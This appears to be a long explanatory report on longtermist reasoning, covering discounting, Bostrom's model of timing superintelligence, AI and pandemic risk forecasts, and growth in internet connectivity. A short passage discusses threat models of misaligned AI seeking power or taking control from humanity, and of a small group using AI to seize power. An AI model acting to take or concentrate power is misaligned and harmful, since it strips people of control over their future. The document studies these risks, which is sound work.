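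A more practical objection is that nobody can predict what an action will do in a thousand years. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says that the effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* gives the usual reply, that some conditions last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. A person who prevents it doesn't need to predict what societies in the distant future will be like to know that they will exist.

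This reply also depends on two forecasts, though vaguer ones: that the future people save will be good on the whole, and that there is a time of perils.

### How much a distant benefit counts

Economists usually discount a future benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and one life now outweighs almost seven trillion lives in a thousand years. The rate is roughly the sum of three parts:

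discount rate ≈ *δ* + *ηg* + *h*

Pure time preference, *δ*, means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. A meta-analysis of experiments found that adults discount benefits to themselves by an average of about 33% a year, while models of whole economies usually assume about 5%. But a government can't infer from people's impatience about their own money how much less a stranger's death in 2126 matters. The choice of *δ* matters a great deal because, even at 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years.

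The discount rate accounts for growth through the term *ηg*, where *g* is the growth rate of income and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year and *η* is one, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by 2% a year. This is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because people don't lose less by dying if they are richer than we are.

The last part, *h*, is the yearly chance that nobody survives to receive the benefit. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year, and at that rate a benefit a thousand years away still keeps 16% of its weight. A longtermist can accept this part without giving up the argument, provided that the risk eventually falls. Shulman and Thornley's case still holds at a 7% discount rate because its benefits arrive within ten years.

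### The Paradox of Doom

If the chance of extinction belongs in the discount rate, a higher chance makes people care less about the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Their model assumes a constant chance *M* of human extinction in each period and a constant chance *m* that any individual dies, whatever their age, and it leaves out every other reason for discounting. Selfish people multiply the value of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period they have to wait, so they treat extinction like any other death. Parents who care about their descendants as much as themselves can offset their own deaths by having children. If births exactly replace deaths, *m* drops out and they multiply only by 1 − *M*. Having children doesn't offset the risk of extinction, because extinction would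 kill their descendants too.

Suppose the yearly chance of death is 2% and people revise their estimate of *M* from 0.2% to 1%. A benefit 50 years away falls from 33% to 22% of its full value for a selfish person, and from 90% to 61% for a devoted parent. The value falls by a third in both cases, so caring about one's descendants doesn't reduce the proportional loss.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but they offer no evidence that people who learn of extinction risk become more impatient. They also allow that people who believe a measure will lower the risk can approve it and revise *M* down again. This exception covers many cases, since hardly anyone would fund prevention they expected to fail. The paradox is more convincing for slow projects such as founding a research field, because people who expect extinction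 within 20 years have little use for results in 40.

### Refuges, values and institutions

Shulman and Thornley's main example of what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects, is refuges. A well-stocked shelter might hold a few thousand people. If a catastrophe killed everyone else, the shelter would have saved almost none of the 8.2 billion people alive today, but its occupants could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want them, as agencies sometimes do for other moral concerns. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

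Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, is a higher priority for people who count only the living than for people who also count future generations, setting aside its role as a risk factor for other existential catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, fifty times his estimate for one that causes an existential catastrophe. Preventing a disruption of connected technology would also be a higher priority for people who count only the living if the disruption killed many people but left the rest able to recover.

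Shulman and Thornley think these differences have little effect on total existential risk, because the most effective measures pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and adopting them reduces the benefit of further measures. In their illustration, the chance of an engineered outbreak is 10%, and the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe is also 10%, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

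The differences are larger for slow changes. Alexander's examples were gradually improving a civilisation's values and raising economic growth by 0.01% a year. The extra growth would make people half a percent richer after 50 years and about 10% richer after a thousand. He added that longtermists rarely work on such changes, because most of them expect AI to end civilisation or transform it within a century.

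MacAskill, replying to Alexander, called the agreement between the two groups "very fragile", if it exists at all. Developers might make AI safe and then use it to make bad values permanent, which he thought could destroy a large share of the future's expected value. A campaign based only on people's own survival would not address this risk. He compared it to telling people to eat less meat for their health, which might lead them to replace beef with chicken. Some people the campaign reached might also want developers to hurry because safe AI would benefit them so much personally.

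### How long to delay superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence shows how someone could arrive at that view. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy whenever

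(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%, but this threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

Waiting is also possible, and the risk may fall as safety research advances. The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's model if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

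| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. If life after launch is much better, discounting can shorten the wait instead. The speed of research matters more than discounting. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, people should launch at once, because waiting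 would add more to their chance of dying than research would take away.

Counting future generations changes the answer because it changes which yearly background risk Binder's rule weighs against safety progress. Bostrom's model behaves almost as if that background risk were a living person's yearly chance of dying of any cause, about 2.5%. If research removes a tenth of the risk it targets each year, waiting is then worthwhile until that risk falls to about 19%. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would count just the threats to everyone at once. If those came to 0.1% a year, they would wait until the targeted risk fell to 1%, as in Binder's example. Starting from 50%, that takes nearly 38 years, during which many of the people in Bostrom's calculation would die.

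Bostrom leaves the analysis that counts future generations to later work, but says he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. People alive today would also disagree about timing. The old and the ill would gain from an earlier launch of superintelligence, while the young have time to wait, although grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake. If medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer.

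Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after developers have built a system but before they release it widely, because researchers learn most from studying the system itself. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is about 16 months. If developers could also choose how fast to build the system, they should build it as soon as possible and then pause for the same 16 months.

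The result assumes that the burst of safety progress happens and that developers would stop. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, countries might accuse one another of cheating, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

### From extinction to what kind of future survives

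Hutchinson thinks longtermists have moved some of their attention from human extinction to other lasting harms, especially a small group using AI to seize extreme power. One reason she gives is that AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes a takeover by machines with wholly alien goals look less likely. Another is that AI has progressed fast enough for ambitious people to see that it could help them gain power, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. She also thinks the American government is less able to manage this than people might have expected.

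She is unsure how far these reasons justify the change. Power struggles inside AI companies have made this danger vivid, and it is easier to build a coalition against dictatorship than against extinction. She also doubts that anyone can predictably make a political order last for millennia. An immortal dictator would remove one of the usual ways tyrannies end, but new technology has also often upset the balance of power.

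MacAskill went further in his comment on Hutchinson's article, putting the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life on Earth from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. If AI took power from humanity, he thought the species would probably survive, since the AI would need almost no resources to keep some people alive. Other commenters thought extinction was much more likely in that case. Even if people survived, permanently losing control of their future could be an existential catastrophe, because that future might lose most of its value.

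His view also matters to those who count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's entire 10% risk estimate for AI as the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. If four in five of those catastrophes killed far fewer people, their 17% estimate for the century would fall to about 10%.

The evidence that priorities have changed is weak. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, and warned that those who replied may not have been typical. Together they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI that seeks power second and biological risks fifth. But he estimates that people concerned with AI safety still devote ten to a hundred times as much money and labour to it as to preventing such concentration of power.

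In another comment on Hutchinson's article, Ben Millwood argued that the hope that settling space will make humanity safe also supports the change. If settling space permanently protects the species, it may also permanently protect the settlers' values and institutions. The first settlers could then determine what kind of civilisation survives. He accepted, though, that survival might be easier to make permanent than anything else.

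## How soon dangerous technologies may arrive, and how good the forecasts are

The share of this century's risk that falls in the coming decade depends largely on timelines, which are probability distributions over the date a technology arrives. Most published timelines are for AI, and their central dates range from 2027 to the 2090s.

### Four ways to forecast an arrival

The simplest method is to extend a trend until it reaches a level that matters. For AI, forecasters often use the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is hard to know what time horizon a given capability requires. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated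 coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one new model impressed Daniel Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought this required from three years of work to one. Together with a faster estimated trend, that moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

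The trend may also be based on the wrong tasks. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can grade, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier. In his data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles shorter tasks than the charts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task it could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company behind the most dramatic recent estimates.

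An explicit model breaks a forecast into parameters that others can challenge. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers one with three parameters. It defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On those guesses, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

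Estimates of the present uplift vary widely, though it should be the easiest of the three to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which brings the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

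Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their answer was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported an answer of 2047 a year earlier. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098.

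Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 invitations received a reply, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The results were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts released them in September 2026. The summary curve depends on which distribution analysts fit to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, and on how they combine the results, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

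Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep a running median of their users' predictions, so their figures are more current. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* cautions that an aggregate can move simply because different people are forecasting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that in February 2025 Metaculus users expected the "first general AI system" in mid-2030. The platform's question list for July 2026 gave October 2032, about two years later, while AI was improving faster than most forecasters expected. The question also relies on tests that a judge can apply, including a two-hour Turing test and robotics tasks, but a system might be dangerous without passing them.

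### Current forecasts side by side

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-range prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The newest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published on 10 November 2026.

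| Forecast | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
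| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 |
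| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions are 56 years apart, although an occupation consists of tasks, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. The forecasts also assume different things about policy. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted opinion, namely whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The Institute had first reported answers to an earlier question of this kind as plain probabilities, and it corrected them after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

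But some of the disagreement is real. A 90th-percentile professional is easier to match than a top expert, yet the panel's median is more than 20 years later than the date to which Lifland and colleagues give about even odds. The cost limit and the wait for panellists to agree might explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different medians even for the same event, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

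But their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's timeline from earlier in 2026 shows how wide one person's uncertainty can be. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050. Ord thinks quoting a single year from such a distribution is misleading, because most people hear "four years" as "between three and five".

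### What changed in November 2026

The November forecast depends mainly on a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are.

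METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher, the first threshold in the table, moved from about 2030 to 2027.

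They then checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027, but this meant discarding nearly all the runs.

These methods are less independent than they seem, since they draw largely on one company's recent record. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.1 and AI causes 80% of the increase, the AI-driven part is only a factor of 1.08, and much of the argument no longer holds. METR also judged that growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster progress, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at only 70–90% of the pace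 in *AI 2027*. The claim in November that the world was five months ahead of that scenario was only about AI-driven acceleration.

Others moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at just under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

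### Whether AI could fit a century into a decade

The timing of advanced AI may also determine when other dangerous technologies arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their growth figures date from March 2025.

1. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year.
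2. The computing power in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go about three times as far. Effective training compute therefore grows more than tenfold a year.
3. The cost of running an AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many AI workers each year.
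4. Once AI does as much research as all humans combined, this growth dominates the total. If humans and AI each contribute one unit, a year later humans contribute 1.05 and AI contributes 25, so total research effort has grown 13-fold.

They allow for these rates slowing, because power shortages and other limits might stop training runs from growing more than another 10,000-fold. They assume that over the decade algorithms also become 1,000 times more efficient and the computing power for running AI grows 10,000-fold. Multiplying the three factors gives a hundred-billion-fold increase, or a little over tenfold a year. They also see a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI faster than further improvements become harder to find. In that case, growth would average about 40-fold a year.

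The weakest step is from research effort to finished technology, because adding researchers can't always speed up experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive in fields such as drug development and particle physics. If a fifth of development time goes on trials, construction and approvals that AI can't shorten, progress would be only five times as fast even if everything else took no time, and a century of progress would take 20 years. It would fit into a decade only if that fixed share were a tenth or less, which seems plausible for mathematics and software but much less so for vaccines.

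A century of technological progress in 20 years would still be dangerous, because people would have less time to decide what to do about each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are even roughly right, engineered diseases and weapons that nobody has yet imagined would come mostly in the years just after advanced AI, rather than evenly over the century.

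### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe directly, rather than when technologies will arrive, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

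In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
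| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The organisers had hoped that months of argument, with prize money at stake, would bring the experts and superforecasters closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that this didn't happen. The two groups disagree most about the most extreme events. For engineered pathogens, experts gave about four times the superforecasters' chance of catastrophe, but a hundred times their chance of extinction.

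Both groups mostly gave very low forecasts of existential risk by 2030, which puts most of the danger after that date. But participants answered before ChatGPT came out, and many forecasters have since moved their AI forecasts to earlier dates.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

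AI produced the largest surprises. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

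A later review found much the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI could do in tests, but they correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

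This is a reason to move superforecasters' AI dates earlier, but it is weak evidence about whether their estimates of catastrophe are too low. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Many of the tournament's short-range questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a forecaster could do well by always predicting that nothing would change. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 hardly favours either the superforecasters or the experts. If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, the superforecasters' 9% for the century implies a 99.6% chance of getting through three years without one, while the experts' 20% implies 99.1%. A correct forecast of extinction could never be scored, because nobody would be alive to do it.

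Forecasts about the causes of a disaster are easier to check because the answers come sooner. The next group of tournament questions closes in 2030 and covers AI's progress and economic effects, and the number of serious disease outbreaks.

### Engineered pandemics

For pandemics, the important question is when people without rare expertise will be able to make a dangerous pathogen. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over a decade, those rates come to about 3% and 14%.

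Most of the experts expected AI to reach that standard only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5% a year, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

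These figures also do not describe an existential risk, since Covid killed far more than 100,000 people without destroying humanity's prospects. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, about three times the tournament experts' estimate for extinction and more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Still, the experts' forecasts suggest that the chance of a serious man-made outbreak could change several-fold within a few years.

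### The coming decade's share of the century's risk

We can use the AI timelines to estimate roughly how much of this century's danger from AI falls in the next ten years. The estimate assumes that any AI catastrophe would come soon after advanced AI arrives, and would be equally likely whenever that happens. Interpolating between Ord's figures, about half of the chance that transformative AI arrives this century falls in the coming decade. For the Institute's panel, the share is about a fifth. Kokotajlo's timeline from before the November update gave a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, roughly four-fifths of the century's total.

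The table applies these shares to Ord's 10% risk from AI and spreads the rest of his one-in-six total evenly over the century, at about 0.8% a decade.

| Whose AI dates | AI risk in the coming decade | Risk from all causes | Share of the century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's panel | 2% | 2.8% | 17% |
| Ord | 5% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Kokotajlo, before November | 8% | 8.7% | 52% |

If the century's risk were spread evenly, 11% of it would fall in the coming decade, and even the slowest of these timelines puts more than that there. The November forecast would raise the decade's share further. So would McAleese's assumption that each year of safety research makes AI less dangerous, because AI would then be riskier if it arrived early. If AI speeds up the arrival of other technologies, some of the risk that the table spreads over later decades also belongs in the coming one. A long delay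 between AI's arrival and any catastrophe would lower the coming decade's share.

Earlier arrival dates can also raise the total risk for the century. Ord's 10% estimate for AI was based on an even chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity. His new timeline implies a roughly 85% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If he still put the chance of then losing control at 20%, and if "transformative" and "more intelligent than humanity" are similar enough thresholds to compare, the century's risk from AI would be about 17%.

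The size of the risk is even more uncertain than its timing. Combining Kokotajlo's dates with the tournament experts' estimates gives an extinction risk of about 2.7% in the coming decade, while using the superforecasters' estimates instead gives about 0.4%.

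## How fast people, devices and AI agents are being connected

The claim about connected technology assumes that connection among people, devices and software agents is growing fast. Connection among people was growing fast in 2012, when the World Economic Forum wrote about "The Dark Side of Connectivity", but that growth has slowed a great deal since then. The data on devices are worse, and AI agents are even harder to count.

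### People online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates how many people use the internet, counting anyone who has gone online in the past three months from any device. The table's figures up to 2025 come from the ITU series reproduced in *Digital Growth Continues but Leaves the Poorest Far Behind* (Asim BN, 2025). Those for 2026 come from *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (IT-Online, 2026).

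| Year | Users (billions) | Share of world population | Average yearly growth in users since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.0 | 16% | |
| 2010 | 2.0 | 28% | 15% |
| 2015 | 3.0 | 40% | 8% |
| 2020 | 4.7 | 60% | 9% |
| 2025 | 6.0 | 74% | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.3 | 76% | 3%, from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025 |

About 200 million people came online in the latest year, much the same as in a typical year between 2005 and 2010. The percentage growth rate was lower because there were already six times as many users. Growth was faster in between, with about half a billion people coming online between 2019 and 2020. The share of humanity online passed 25% in 2009, 50% in 2019 and 75% in 2026, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). The rise from 25% to 50% therefore took ten years, and the rise from 50% to 75% took seven.

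Growth of 15% a year could not have lasted. It would have produced 16 billion users by 2025, about twice the number of people on Earth. A quantity with a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve instead:

yearly growth = *g* × (1 − *s*/*K*)

Here *s* is the share of people online, *K* is the ceiling and *g* is the growth rate when hardly anyone is online. Early on, users attract others, and almost everyone they might attract is still offline. Later, most of those people have joined, and the rest are harder to reach because they are poor, live far from a good network or don't want to connect. The ITU counts 95% as universal use because some people may never want to connect (*Almost three-quarters of the population are online*, 2025). With a ceiling of 95%, a curve drawn through only the 2005 and 2010 figures puts 77% of people online in 2025, close to the actual 74%. For 2015, it is six points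 too high.

In high-income countries, 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. 5G mobile networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. Most of the people still to come online therefore live where networks are slowest. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is already online, connection can grow mainly through more devices, more traffic or more reliance on existing links.

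The number of people online is no longer growing fast on either the ITU's count or DataReportal's, but the latest growth rate is uncertain because the ITU's revisions can be larger than a year's growth. *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised the ITU's estimate for 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* puts the number of users at 6.15 billion in October 2026, up only 0.9% in a year, though DataReportal warns that the true rate is higher because of late reporting.

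### Traffic

Internet traffic has grown much faster than the number of users. According to Bug's *Internetski promet snažno raste diljem svijeta*, which reports ITU data, fixed networks carried about 3,100 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) in 2020 and 7,300 in 2025, while mobile traffic rose from about 560 exabytes to 1,500. Total traffic grew by 19% a year and the number of users by 5%, so annual traffic per user nearly doubled, from about 780 gigabytes to 1,470.

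Part of this was a burst in the first year of the Covid pandemic. The ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) puts growth in fixed traffic since 2021 at 16% a year, which implies a jump of about 30% between 2020 and 2021. The totals are also partly guesswork, because the ITU says only 29% of countries reported fixed traffic and 37% reported mobile traffic. They cover everything end users send and receive, so they don't measure how much of it crosses borders or how far one country relies on computers in another.

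The ITU compares counting subscriptions alone to counting roads without knowing how many vehicles use them. But the volume of traffic doesn't measure how much people depend on a connection. Watching films at a higher resolution adds a lot of traffic and hardly any dependence, whereas a payment terminal that a shop can't trade without sends very little data.

### The forecast of 50 billion devices

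In March 2010, Hans Vestberg, the chief executive of the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, told Fortune (2010) that "by 2020 we will have 50 billion connected devices", including pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters. A year later, Dave Evans of the network company Cisco published the same forecast (IEEE Spectrum, *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020 Is Outdated*). In his white paper, Evans started from an estimate of 500 million devices in 2003 and predicted 25 billion by 2015. He cautioned that his figures didn't account for rapid advances in technology, so he may have expected them to prove too low. RCR Wireless' *Reality Check* (2016) lists an even higher forecast from IBM, of a trillion connected devices by 2015.

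The forecast of 50 billion covered everything from phones to smart televisions to tractors. About 20 billion of these were to be machines with their own mobile connection, according to Hunn in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*. The forecast failed worst for these machines. By 2016 Ericsson expected only 1.5 billion of them in 2021, according to the American government's *Trends on Tuesday* (2016). Total Telecom reported that Ericsson had also cut its forecast for all connected devices in 2020 to 26 billion. Cisco's later yearly series gave 16.3 billion devices and connections in 2015, about a third fewer than Evans had predicted for that year. It forecast 26.3 billion for 2020, or growth of 10% a year.

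There is no official count of the devices actually connected to match the ITU's count of people. D'mello (2020), in *Missing 41bn IoT devices*, reports a figure of about 9 billion from Eseye, a company that sells connections for such devices. Eseye subtracted this from 50 billion and declared 41 billion missing, but the comparison is unfair because its figure covers only the "internet of things" (sensors, meters, machines and so on) and leaves out phones and computers. Ericsson counted 7.1 billion mobile phones in 2016 and expected 8.6 billion by 2021, which suggests about 8 billion in 2020. Adding these to Eseye's figure gives about 17 billion devices, and computers and tablets might bring the total to around 20 billion.

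So the forecast of 50 billion was probably too high by a factor of two or three, though it was right that connected devices would multiply. Even 20 billion would be forty times the 2003 figure, or growth of about 24% a year. Ericsson and Cisco also stood to profit from selling the equipment, which is a reason to be careful with companies' forecasts for newer kinds of connection.

### Counting links instead of users

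The number of possible links grows faster than the number of users. A network of *n* users has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so 10 users have 45 and 20 users have 190. Robert Metcalfe, a pioneer of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, proposed in 1980 that the value of a network is proportional to the square of its number of users (Converge Digest, 2006). The reasoning is that each member can reach *n* − 1 others and that every connection is worth the same (Van Hove, 2016).

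Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) thought this greatly overestimated the value, and repeated the argument with Bob Briscoe in 2006. People care far more about some contacts than others. Suppose your second most valuable contact is worth 1/2 as much to you as the first, the third 1/3 as much, and so on. The whole network is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to you, which grows roughly as log *n*. Adding this up over all *n* members gives a total value that grows roughly as *n* log *n*.

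| | Growth from 2005 to 2026 | Growth in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Users, *n* | 6.3-fold | 3.3% |
| Possible pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 40-fold | 6.7% |
| Value by *n* log *n* | 6.9-fold | 3.4% |

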